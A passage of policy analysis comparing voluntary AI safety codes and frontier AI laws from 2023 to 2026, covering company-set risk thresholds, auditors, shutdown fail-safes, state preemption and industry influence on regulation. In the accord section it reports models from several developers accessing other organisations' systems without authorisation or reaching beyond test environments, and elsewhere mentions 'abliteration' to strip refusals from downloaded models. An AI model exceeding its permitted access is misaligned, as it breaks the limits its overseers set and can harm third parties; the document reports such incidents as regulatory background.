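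The difficulty with this promise is that each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government and others "as appropriate". The company then assesses the model, selects safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. It has to stop only if it concludes that this risk exceeds the threshold and that no safeguard will bring it below the threshold. The text also allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publicly explains the change.

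Suppose a company's threshold is that its model must not give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus, and tests before release suggest that it would. The company could cancel the model, train it to refuse such requests and judge the remaining risk acceptable, or decide that the threshold was badly drawn, publish a new one with its reasons, and release the model under that. It is hard to find a sentence in the text that rules out the third option, though it might look like bad faith. The company would most clearly break its promise if it found that the model was over the threshold and carried on anyway.

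There is a reasonable case for marking the cell "Required" anyway, because the promise leaves no discretion once its condition is met. The signatories also accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which would let outsiders catch a company that ignored its own rule. A reader convinced by this could change the Seoul mark, and perhaps those for the EU and G7 codes, where the developer also judges whether a risk is acceptable.

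The entry in the table is "Developer" partly because of how companies carried out the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit. Vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would decide, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. If outsiders can't tell whether a company has crossed its threshold, only the company can judge whether it has.

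In the same assessment, a company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median, which puts the median at about 18%. Most of the companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying each other.

The G7 code has an older version of the promise, that organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, among other things. This is broader than Seoul's clause, which covers only severe risks that no safeguard can reduce, but in practice it gives developers much less guidance. The code doesn't require anyone to define "substantial" in advance, test a model against that definition or explain a decision to go ahead, so a developer that never halted anything could always say that none of its systems had posed such a risk.

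### Auditors who check the controls

The full title of Trump's September 2026 accord is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) At first, the accord seems to do more than the other texts to take decisions away from developers, because it brings in outside auditors and independent directors.

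The accord has four layers, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quoted at length. In the first, a company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems. That clause followed admissions by three of the signatories. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

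In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work. In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent board committee then receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The text defines the auditor's task narrowly. If a company installs an alarm that goes off when a model tries to leave its test environment, the auditor can confirm that the alarm works. The task doesn't include judging whether the company should train or release such a model. The auditor could also find that a weak control works exactly as the company intended.

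The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* noted that the text also leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor, which methods to use and what a report must contain. Business Standard's *US AI accord* added that the signatories had not agreed on a government-appointed auditor. If a company picks the firm and defines its task, the audit is still developer-run evaluation, though a careful auditor with full access could make it much better than an internal review.

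The board committee is the part that could affect a release. Its work would show directors bad audit results, and directors can overrule managers who want to launch on schedule. The National Law Review considered this potentially significant because a company may have a large financial incentive to release a model before it has resolved the risks. But when an auditor finds a serious problem, the text requires the committee only to make sure someone fixes it. The directors also belong to the company, so even if they are independent of its managers, their consent would not be independent approval.

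The accord's blank under "Disclosure" is more surprising, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all promised public reports in 2023. Audit reports go to the board, and the companies did not promise to publish them. The accord does not cancel the earlier promises, so the blank means only that it adds no public disclosure beyond them.

The signatories' remark about eventually codifying "these steps" also covers only the controls and audits. If Congress followed the suggestion, it would make internal monitoring, auditing and board oversight compulsory, but liability or approval requirements would need separate action.

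### Shutdowns and damage in the Paris text

The Paris declaration, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), comes closer than any of the other texts to including the neglected instruments. Three of its passages could be read as exceptions to the pattern in the table.

On testing, governments, researchers and companies together committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight from those authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. A few paragraphs later in the full text on Government.nl, the developers' own list commits them to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A lawyer might argue that the specific promise limits the general one, or that companies have to honour both, but no court or regulator is responsible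 for settling the question.

President Macron described the result more simply in a post quoted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, the first being better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. The signatories did agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would be useful because results from different companies are often hard to compare. But outsiders will do the evaluating only as often as companies find it appropriate.

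Oversight by national authorities could come to resemble approval if a government made its consent part of the standard, but the text does not require any government to do so. It is also unclear which authority would be responsible for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, because all three are American and the United States did not sign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc.

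Developers also promised fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This is an advance on most of the earlier texts, which concentrate on what happens before a public release, and it matters when a model causes trouble while the company is still testing it. Each company still decides when to shut a model down, so the cell for pauses is marked "Developer".

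The brake also works only on operations the developer controls. Several signatories, such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, release models that anyone can download, and a company can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. The signatories acknowledged a related risk, that users may remove a model's safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which alters a downloaded model so it no longer refuses dangerous requests. They said it was important to address this while preserving the benefits of open models, but didn't say how.

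The table's only "Government" mark comes from the passage on damage. The legal frameworks that policymakers had in mind would also cover harm that crosses borders. Their stated purposes were to protect the people affected and "to provide AI companies with legal certainty for their economic development".

Those reasons can conflict. A law that made developers pay for any catastrophe their models contributed to, even if they had not been careless, would clarify responsibility. So would a law that capped what they owe at a modest sum. Investors might prefer the certainty of the cap, while victims would almost certainly prefer the first law. A government could pass either one, or keep discussing the matter, without contradicting what it signed.

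### The argument over first steps

Most critics of the two 2026 texts focused on enforcement. The National Law Review noted that the Joint Commitment has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacked effective enforcement, and Stanciuc's article pointed out that the signatories had not agreed on shared limits on risk.

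The lack of shared limits and the lack of enforcement are separate complaints. A regulator could fully enforce the Joint Commitment and still have no grounds to stop a dangerous release, because the companies promised only monitoring, audits and fixes. Shared limits would provide a standard for refusing a release, but companies could ignore them without enforcement, so binding rules on dangerous models would need both.

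American law may offer a partial remedy. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken public promises as deception in other fields, such as privacy. A company that announced an outside audit and never commissioned one might face such action. The commission would find it much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's term.

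Defenders of the accord mostly presented it as a beginning. "The idea isn’t that this is the only thing that we will ever do," Mark Zuckerberg said, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He called it a start that the whole industry could agree on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also stressed that it was only "a start". Basu reported that David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump on AI, instead treated the accord as mission accomplished and declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

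There are also arguments for the accord's design. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but argued that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The National Law Review likened the structure to the one used by banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies, where managers run controls, an internal team tests them, outsiders test them again and the board supervises. Regulators often know less about a new model than its developer does, and detailed technical rules could be out of date within months. A duty to have working controls and let an independent party test them might last longer.

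That argument is a fairly strong defence of audits but a weaker case for relying on audits alone, because the industries in the comparison also have regulators. A bank has internal auditors and a board committee, but it also needs a licence, and a supervisor can close it. The accord adopts the internal checks and leaves out the licence and the supervisor. Londoño might see that omission as an advantage, while a critic of the industry would see it as the main problem with the accord.

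In 2023 the White House called its voluntary AI commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and added that AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". Three years later, a different president signed another voluntary text with some of the same companies, and several of the people involved again described it as a start. At the federal level, the first step had not led to the binding obligations the White House had in mind. The European Union did pass a binding law in the meantime, so this history doesn't show that voluntary codes always take the place of legislation.

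The change in tone may also affect bargaining. A government that says binding rules are coming gives companies a reason to accept a stricter code, as in the earlier numerical example, where a higher fallback led to a better offer. In 2026 the signatories said only that it "may make sense" to legislate at some point, and Trump told companies to police themselves. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a report in the conservative Western Journal, described the White House as trying to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation". A company that expected the government to avoid regulation had little to lose by offering weaker commitments.

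### What an empty cell leaves open

The codes are voluntary, which can explain the blanks under licensing, since a code can't set up a licensing authority. This explains the blanks for the other four instruments less well. A company could promise to carry insurance against large-scale harm, to keep its training runs below a fixed size, to halt when a body it does not control told it to, or not to release a model until an outside institute agreed. None of these promises would need a statute, though a company might hesitate to go first if its rivals made no such promise.

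Governments could also have put more of the table's options into the codes. They wrote the G7 code and helped write the Paris text, and a sentence naming licensing as a task for national authorities would have been enough for a mark in the table. The Paris passages on damage and whistleblowers show that a document signed by companies can also set tasks for governments.

Two texts can omit the same option for different reasons, but the table uses the same word for both. Officials in the Biden White House might have left licensing out of the 2023 commitments because they expected Congress to deal with such matters, which would fit their call for new laws. That explanation is much less plausible for a text signed by a president who wanted companies to regulate themselves.

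Lists of signatories do not help much either. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the Joint Commitment, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft signed in Paris six weeks later. Google and Meta signed the Joint Commitment but did not sign in Paris. These choices could reflect objections to particular clauses, or simply whom the hosts asked to sign.

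The most puzzling omission is the lack of a pause in the Joint Commitment. Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter on the accord also reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down. The idea had support inside the industry too. The Tribune reported that the White House summit followed suggestions from technology executives to slow development or risk losing control, and Basu called Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Yet Amodei met with the president and signed a commitment that doesn't mention it. He may not have raised the idea that day, the other companies may have refused it, or Trump may have ruled it out. The text is consistent with all three.

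## How company practice becomes the menu for codes and laws

The sources of the options in a code can often be traced, though the text seldom explains why other options are missing. The company safety framework has one of the clearest histories. In this kind of document, a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, sets its own threshold for each, and describes the precautions it will take when a model reaches it. Anthropic published the first prominent example in September 2023. By the end of 2025, California and New York had passed laws requiring such documents, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed a national requirement.

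### From one company's policy to state law

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or showed early signs of being able to act on its own. The company promised to test for these abilities during training, to have stronger safeguards ready for level 3, and to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In 2026 it removed the promise to pause.

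Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, with originating the framework that inspired its policy. The policy therefore drew on outside research as well as the company's own knowledge, but Anthropic's board could amend it. Anthropic could have given an outside body a veto, for example by promising not to release a level 3 model until that body agreed that the safeguards were good enough.

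The British government took up the idea almost at once. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, it asked leading developers to set out their safety policies under nine headings, and it published its own guide to emerging practice under the same headings. The first, "responsible capability scaling", was close to the name Anthropic had given its policy five weeks earlier. Officials drew on academics and civil society groups as well as companies, and they did not present the guide as mandatory. Ministers could have added a tenth heading on which decisions a company would accept from a regulator, but they asked companies only for their own policies.

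OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies promised to set their own thresholds. Governments knew that the obvious addition was a threshold common to all companies. At the same summit, ministers from more than two dozen countries said they would work on shared proposals about when risks become severe, in time for the next summit in Paris. The Paris summit, in February 2025, produced no common thresholds. It is unclear who let the idea drop, but the French hosts' shift of the agenda towards investment and adoption may explain it.

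California wrote this format into law in September 2025 with SB 53. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year. These larger companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that ignores its own framework breaks the law, which is a big change from the voluntary commitments made in Seoul. But it can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

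Legislators had considered stronger options. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. That veto was a public decision on a bill that both chambers had passed, so it does not count as a nondecision. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law has no audit requirement.

New York came closest to adding something different. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have assessed the risk first, but a court could have disagreed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amendments replaced much of the text with language based on California's law, removed the prohibition and cut the highest fine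 from $30 million to $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added a state office that developers must register with. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Here an existing text replaced a stronger option. People wanted the prohibition, and the legislature had the authority to adopt it and did, but Governor Hochul's amendments removed it. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the original bill, so industry pressure could explain the change. Hochul said the leading technology states would now share a benchmark, and a governor worried about clashing state rules could have copied California without any lobbying.

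### What Congress copied and what it added

The federal proposals used the same material. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that, according to analysts at the law firm DLA Piper, the draft's rules for developers appear to draw on laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office, in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), described the draft as a way to "elevate" leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to nationwide standards.

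Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills and put its safety rules in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July. Nearly three years after Anthropic's policy, large developers would still choose their own risk thresholds under the bill. A large developer's framework would have to identify the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer" and explain how the company incorporates widely accepted approaches, including those of industry.

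However, the bill would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with whatever it wrote. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, which would need a federal licence and proof of its independence from the industry.

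If one of these verifiers finds that a company's safeguards are too weak, it tells the company and the department and recommends corrections. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. The company must publish a redacted version of the verifier's report. The department could write rules on when corrections are mandatory, but the bill does not require the verifier's approval before a release. The verifier needs a licence, while the developer needs only an up-to-date registration, for which it pays a fee.

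If the verifier thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The first order could last 45 days. A final order could last another 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. None of the codes contains anything like this, so a format that began inside a company can be extended to let the government suspend that company's models. The secretary could use this power only in an emergency, though, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

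The bill would also let the department raise the computing threshold above 10^26 operations, but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### How the format spreads

The simplest explanation for this copying is that it saves work. A legislator with a few months and a small staff can adapt an existing framework law much faster than they can design a licensing authority. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also thought that large companies may want a law that codifies what they already do, because they avoid new compliance costs while their competitors have to catch up. Another interviewee, who led an American think tank, thought that companies selectively share examples of responsible behaviour to influence the "regulatory imagination of what good practices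 look like".

A bill that follows a familiar template can still fail. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that used the same 10^26 threshold and required a public safety plan from the largest developers and incident reports to the state. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the senate.

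How a law defines the problem also affects which remedies seem to fit. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime, or escaped control. Testing for a few dangerous abilities is a natural response to that definition, which excludes harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents. Someone who thinks the problem is a race, in which companies move too fast to test anything properly, will find a pause or a compute limit more useful.

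One AI ethics researcher described a similar effect to Wei and colleagues, but from the opposite political direction. The researcher said that a heavy focus on generating text and images lets companies ignore the use of AI by police and armed forces, and that companies treat those uses as someone else's responsibility when anyone raises them. This researcher would probably list different missing options from those discussed here, so people can share the concern about agenda-setting without agreeing on a remedy.

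Metrics can narrow a debate further. The same researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main measure of ethical AI, though it covers only a small part of the harm. Dangerous abilities are also easier to measure than trustworthiness. A laboratory can score how much a model helps a novice with a virology task, and a company can set a threshold for that score, but there is no comparable score for whether the company should be the one to decide what happens next.

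Choosing a metric can also settle a question of values without much discussion. The FRONTIER Act counts a model's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model may carry more risk and still pass. Someone who believes there should be a fixed limit on the risk a company may impose on the public would reject this standard, however accurately a verifier applied it.

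Technical vocabulary gives companies another advantage. The former staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Under Anthropic's original policy, for instance, the company would retest its models after each fourfold increase in effective computing power. An official could spend weeks learning what "effective" means and whether twofold would be better, and form a useful opinion about when to test, without learning anything about who should act on the result. Wei and colleagues add that technical discussion can improve regulation. An official who skipped it would probably write a worse testing rule.

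Reporting forms can then preserve these choices. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire on how companies apply the G7's Hiroshima code. Its seven sections cover subjects such as identifying risks, information security and labelling AI-generated content. Companies explain, for example, how they classify risks and whether they use outside experts to assess them. A company can answer every question without stating whether anyone outside it could have prevented a release, because the code gives no one that role.

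The next set of drafters will draw on these answers. They will find many descriptions of testing and hardly any of outside approval, and may reasonably conclude that testing is the established practice. The OECD could show the gap by also asking whether any outside body had the power to refuse a release in the past year and, if so, whether it used that power. Most companies would presumably answer that no outside body had that power.

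### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in early 2024, before any of these laws existed. The experts most often named agenda-setting (15 interviews), direct advocacy (13), influence through academia (10) and information management (nine). One think-tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's policy and the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Events since then in California and New York are consistent with that warning.

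That 15 experts cited agenda-setting does not mean that all 15 believe company frameworks determine which laws are possible. The category included companies' own safety policies, but also claims about an arms race with China and arguments that regulation would harm innovation. The experts were also prompted, because the interviewer showed each of them a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant. They did not simply agree with everything in the table, since it also listed donations and gifts, which only four considered important at the time.

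Two interviewees had worked in Congress, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They could report what they had observed and heard, but not what companies intended. Most experts thought industry had not yet captured American policy, which is compatible with thinking that companies had great influence over its agenda. Wei and colleagues note that such agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

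In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 conference paper, Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories, then read 100 news articles and marked each mechanism they found. They used 25 articles to check that the categories worked and the other 75, all from Reuters, to see which mechanisms were most common. They recorded 249 instances in total. The most frequent categories were influence over public discourse and knowledge, and the evasion or contested interpretation of laws such as those on copyright and privacy. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating.

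The average of about two and a half instances per article reflects what journalists reported and how the researchers classified it. An accusation that a company violated copyright adds to the total even if the company influenced no AI code. Articles about companies and regulation will also contain more examples than a random selection of policy decisions would. Birhane and colleagues call their study "primarily descriptive and interpretive" and say it does not try to quantify how much capture occurs or what causes it. They also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Other evidence might justify that, but the 249 instances cannot show how often companies changed an outcome.

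The study is more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for. A researcher could check, for example, which of the 27 were present when Hochul removed New York's prohibition, but would still need to find out whether she would have made the same change without them.

### The case for copying companies

Governments have sensible reasons to start with company practice. Developers have run the tests and know which ones are feasible, while a rule that nobody has tried may be impossible to follow or miss the danger. A framework law also gives a regulator information from the start. If California later decides that the thresholds companies set for themselves are too weak, it will have several years of published frameworks and incident reports to help it choose better ones.

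The format also has support well beyond the companies. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He expected that part of the debate to move quickly. A legislature with little time has good reason to pass measures that both groups support, so licensing can stay off the agenda even if no company works to keep it off.

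The frameworks are tested in the sense that companies have used them, but there is much less evidence that they work. The 2025 assessment discussed earlier found that most of the twelve frameworks it examined fell far short of the industry's best practices. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accessed systems they should not have, although all three companies already had frameworks. The frameworks might have prevented worse incidents, but nobody can tell from the published record.

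Relying on what companies have tried also favours policies they can test alone. A company can run an evaluation by itself, but it can't test a licensing system, because that requires an authority with the power to refuse permission. If officials accept only evidence from AI companies' own practice, licensing will always look untested. They could look instead at aviation or nuclear power, where regulators have decades of experience with refusing permission. This evidence might count against licensing, since AI models change faster than aircraft, but officials would at least be comparing it with the other options.

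The role of ARC Evals is a better defence. If a non-profit worried about catastrophe originated the framework, it is hard to argue that companies designed the format to protect themselves. But the framework's origin doesn't explain its success. Researchers also proposed licences for frontier developers in 2023, and none of the codes adopted that idea. Governments may have copied the proposal that a company had already put into practice, or scaling policies may have been cheaper and easier to agree on. Comparing many outside proposals, including some that companies adopted and some that they did not, could help to separate these explanations.

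### How preemption could close the menu

Until now, a state that disliked the template could try something else. A federal law could end that by preempting state law. Congress would then choose which options the states may consider, as well as which rules apply nationally.

Obernolte and Trahan's proposal has had three versions of this rule:

| Version | State rules it would override | What happens to stricter state rules |
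|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Overridden if they concern development |
| July 2026 bill | New duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reporting | Overridden in those three areas |
| November 2026 summary | Laws weaker than the federal one | They survive |

The June federal draft would have ruled out the most options. For three years, states could not have required a licence to train large models, capped the computing power used for training or paused training, because all three measures regulate development. This would have applied even though the draft contained no federal licence, cap or pause. The draft preserved state laws on how people use AI and general laws such as those on consumer protection.

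Critics focused on what states would lose. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter that Fiefia also signed, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state measures in court.

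The July bill was narrower. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explained that states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas the bill regulates. The summary named SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the kind of statutes the clause was aimed at, although the word "new" might appear to spare laws already in force. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the new version as an improvement but still objected to preemption.

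Licensing, compute limits and pauses are not among the three areas. A state could argue that it was still free to require a licence, but a developer could reply that the licence was really an audit requirement, especially if the state granted it based on safety tests, and a court would have to decide. The clause would most clearly stop states from improving the measures they already have, for example by replacing a developer's own thresholds with public ones. It would be less clear whether states could use measures that none has tried.

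The summary contains a similar restriction on the federal government. The Commerce Department would be the only federal body that could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have to do so through emergency orders. This would protect developers from improvised orders by other agencies. But if the department was too slow or too friendly to the industry, no other agency could restrict a model because of such a risk.

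On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that reversed the July clause's effect on stricter state laws. Her "floor preemption" would keep any state law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California could then add audits or public thresholds, and New York could restore the prohibition it dropped. In the terms of the earlier bargaining example, a federal minimum would raise the fallback for states with no law, while the July clause could have lowered it for states planning stronger laws.

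The revision is not yet a bill that Congress can vote on. Trahan had not released its full text by the end of November. According to a Politico report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, which improves the prospects for a minimum that states may exceed, but President Trump could still veto it.

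The industry's main argument for a single rulebook is that conflicting state laws are expensive. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, pointed to laws that require companies to verify a user's age and others that restrict the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also said inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. His association has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

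This argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for frontier safety laws. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and few small businesses can afford that much computation. Companies that spend billions of dollars on a model can also afford to prepare several versions of a safety report. They would have a more serious problem if two states required incompatible safeguards for the same model, which could happen if more states wrote technical rules.

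The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But a state may still back down before a court decides. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending. Butler's group complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

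Someone would also have to decide which state laws exceed a federal minimum. If two laws require the same kind of report, the one with the shorter deadline is more protective. But if a state requires an independent body to approve each new model and asks developers to publish less than the federal law does, its law is stronger on independent approval and weaker on disclosure, and it is not obvious which law is more protective overall. A judge comparing the two clause by clause against the federal list of duties might strike down the state's reporting rules and leave the approval requirement standing, or might decide that the approval requirement falls outside the comparison.

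## What changed and what did not in the drafting of the EU code

American legislators borrowed from company frameworks when they wrote their laws, whereas the European Union passed its law first. The AI Act set duties for developers of the most capable models in 2024, and independent experts then wrote a code of practice on how to meet them. They released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text of July 2025. Most AI codes are published without a public record of earlier versions, but these four texts let readers see how clauses changed and check whether any policy instruments were added or removed.

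### What the AI Act had settled

Article 55 of the Act places four extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. It may affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

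The Act covers these duties in only a few lines. It does not specify who should test a model or how many days count as undue delay. Article 56 therefore provides for a code that puts the duties into practice, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, explained in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

A company that signs can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that such a company may face closer scrutiny. Even for a company that signs, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

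Article 55 applies to a company whether or not it signs the code. Article 56 would have let the Commission write common rules itself if the experts had missed their deadline or if its AI Office had found the code inadequate. In the earlier bargaining example, a government in this position has a fallback well above zero.

Companies did not write the code either. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All participants could answer surveys and attend working groups. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) recorded 427, 354 and 336 submissions over three rounds of consultation. But the chairs also held separate workshops for developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl,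 two groups that track lobbying, complained in April 2025 that these workshops gave developers privileged access.

### Discrimination leaves the main list

The November draft named six systemic risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins listed them as cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Developers had to base their risk assessments on this list.

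In December the drafters divided the risks into "selected" ones and additional ones for companies to consider. In March they moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights into the optional group. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

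A company has to do much more about a risk on that list than about one off it. For each of the four listed risks, it must run tests and define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached. For other risks, it must consider five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide whether its model poses a systemic risk of each type. The examples it must draw on include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. If it concludes that its model poses no such risk, it has nothing further to test. Calling these risks "optional" in the final version is therefore slightly too strong, because companies must look for them but may decide that there are none.

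Automated AI research also lost its separate entry, but this had less effect. Developers still have to consider the danger because the final definition of loss of control covers models that autonomously create or improve other models.

The March draft cited other EU laws to justify the change on fundamental rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that those laws do not address the risks to rights from general-purpose models.

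Another argument for a shorter list is that the Act defines a systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and small, old models can discriminate as well. But CDT cited research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understand the dialect better. If that finding holds generally, some forms of discrimination get worse as models improve.

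In *Recital 110*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, legislators had also listed harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content among possible systemic risks. Recitals help courts and officials interpret a law but impose no duties, so the code's drafters were free to give these risks less prominence.

It is much easier to find out who opposed the change than who wanted it, because the chairs did not attribute individual changes to anyone. They described the drafts as compromises between many groups, including developers and civil society. Developers had an obvious interest in testing for fewer risks. Experts who worry mainly about catastrophes may also have preferred a short list of risks, because it directs effort towards the dangers they consider worst.

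### Outside evaluators

The November draft asked, in fairly open terms, for independent experts to test models before release. The December draft made outside assessment a separate commitment. In early 2025, several large developers and their trade associations objected that the Act did not require anyone outside the company to test a model. Their objection had some basis, since Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't mention outside evaluators.

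Samwald and colleagues kept the requirement in the final text but moved it to an appendix, where they ask companies to have qualified independent evaluators test each model, with two exemptions.

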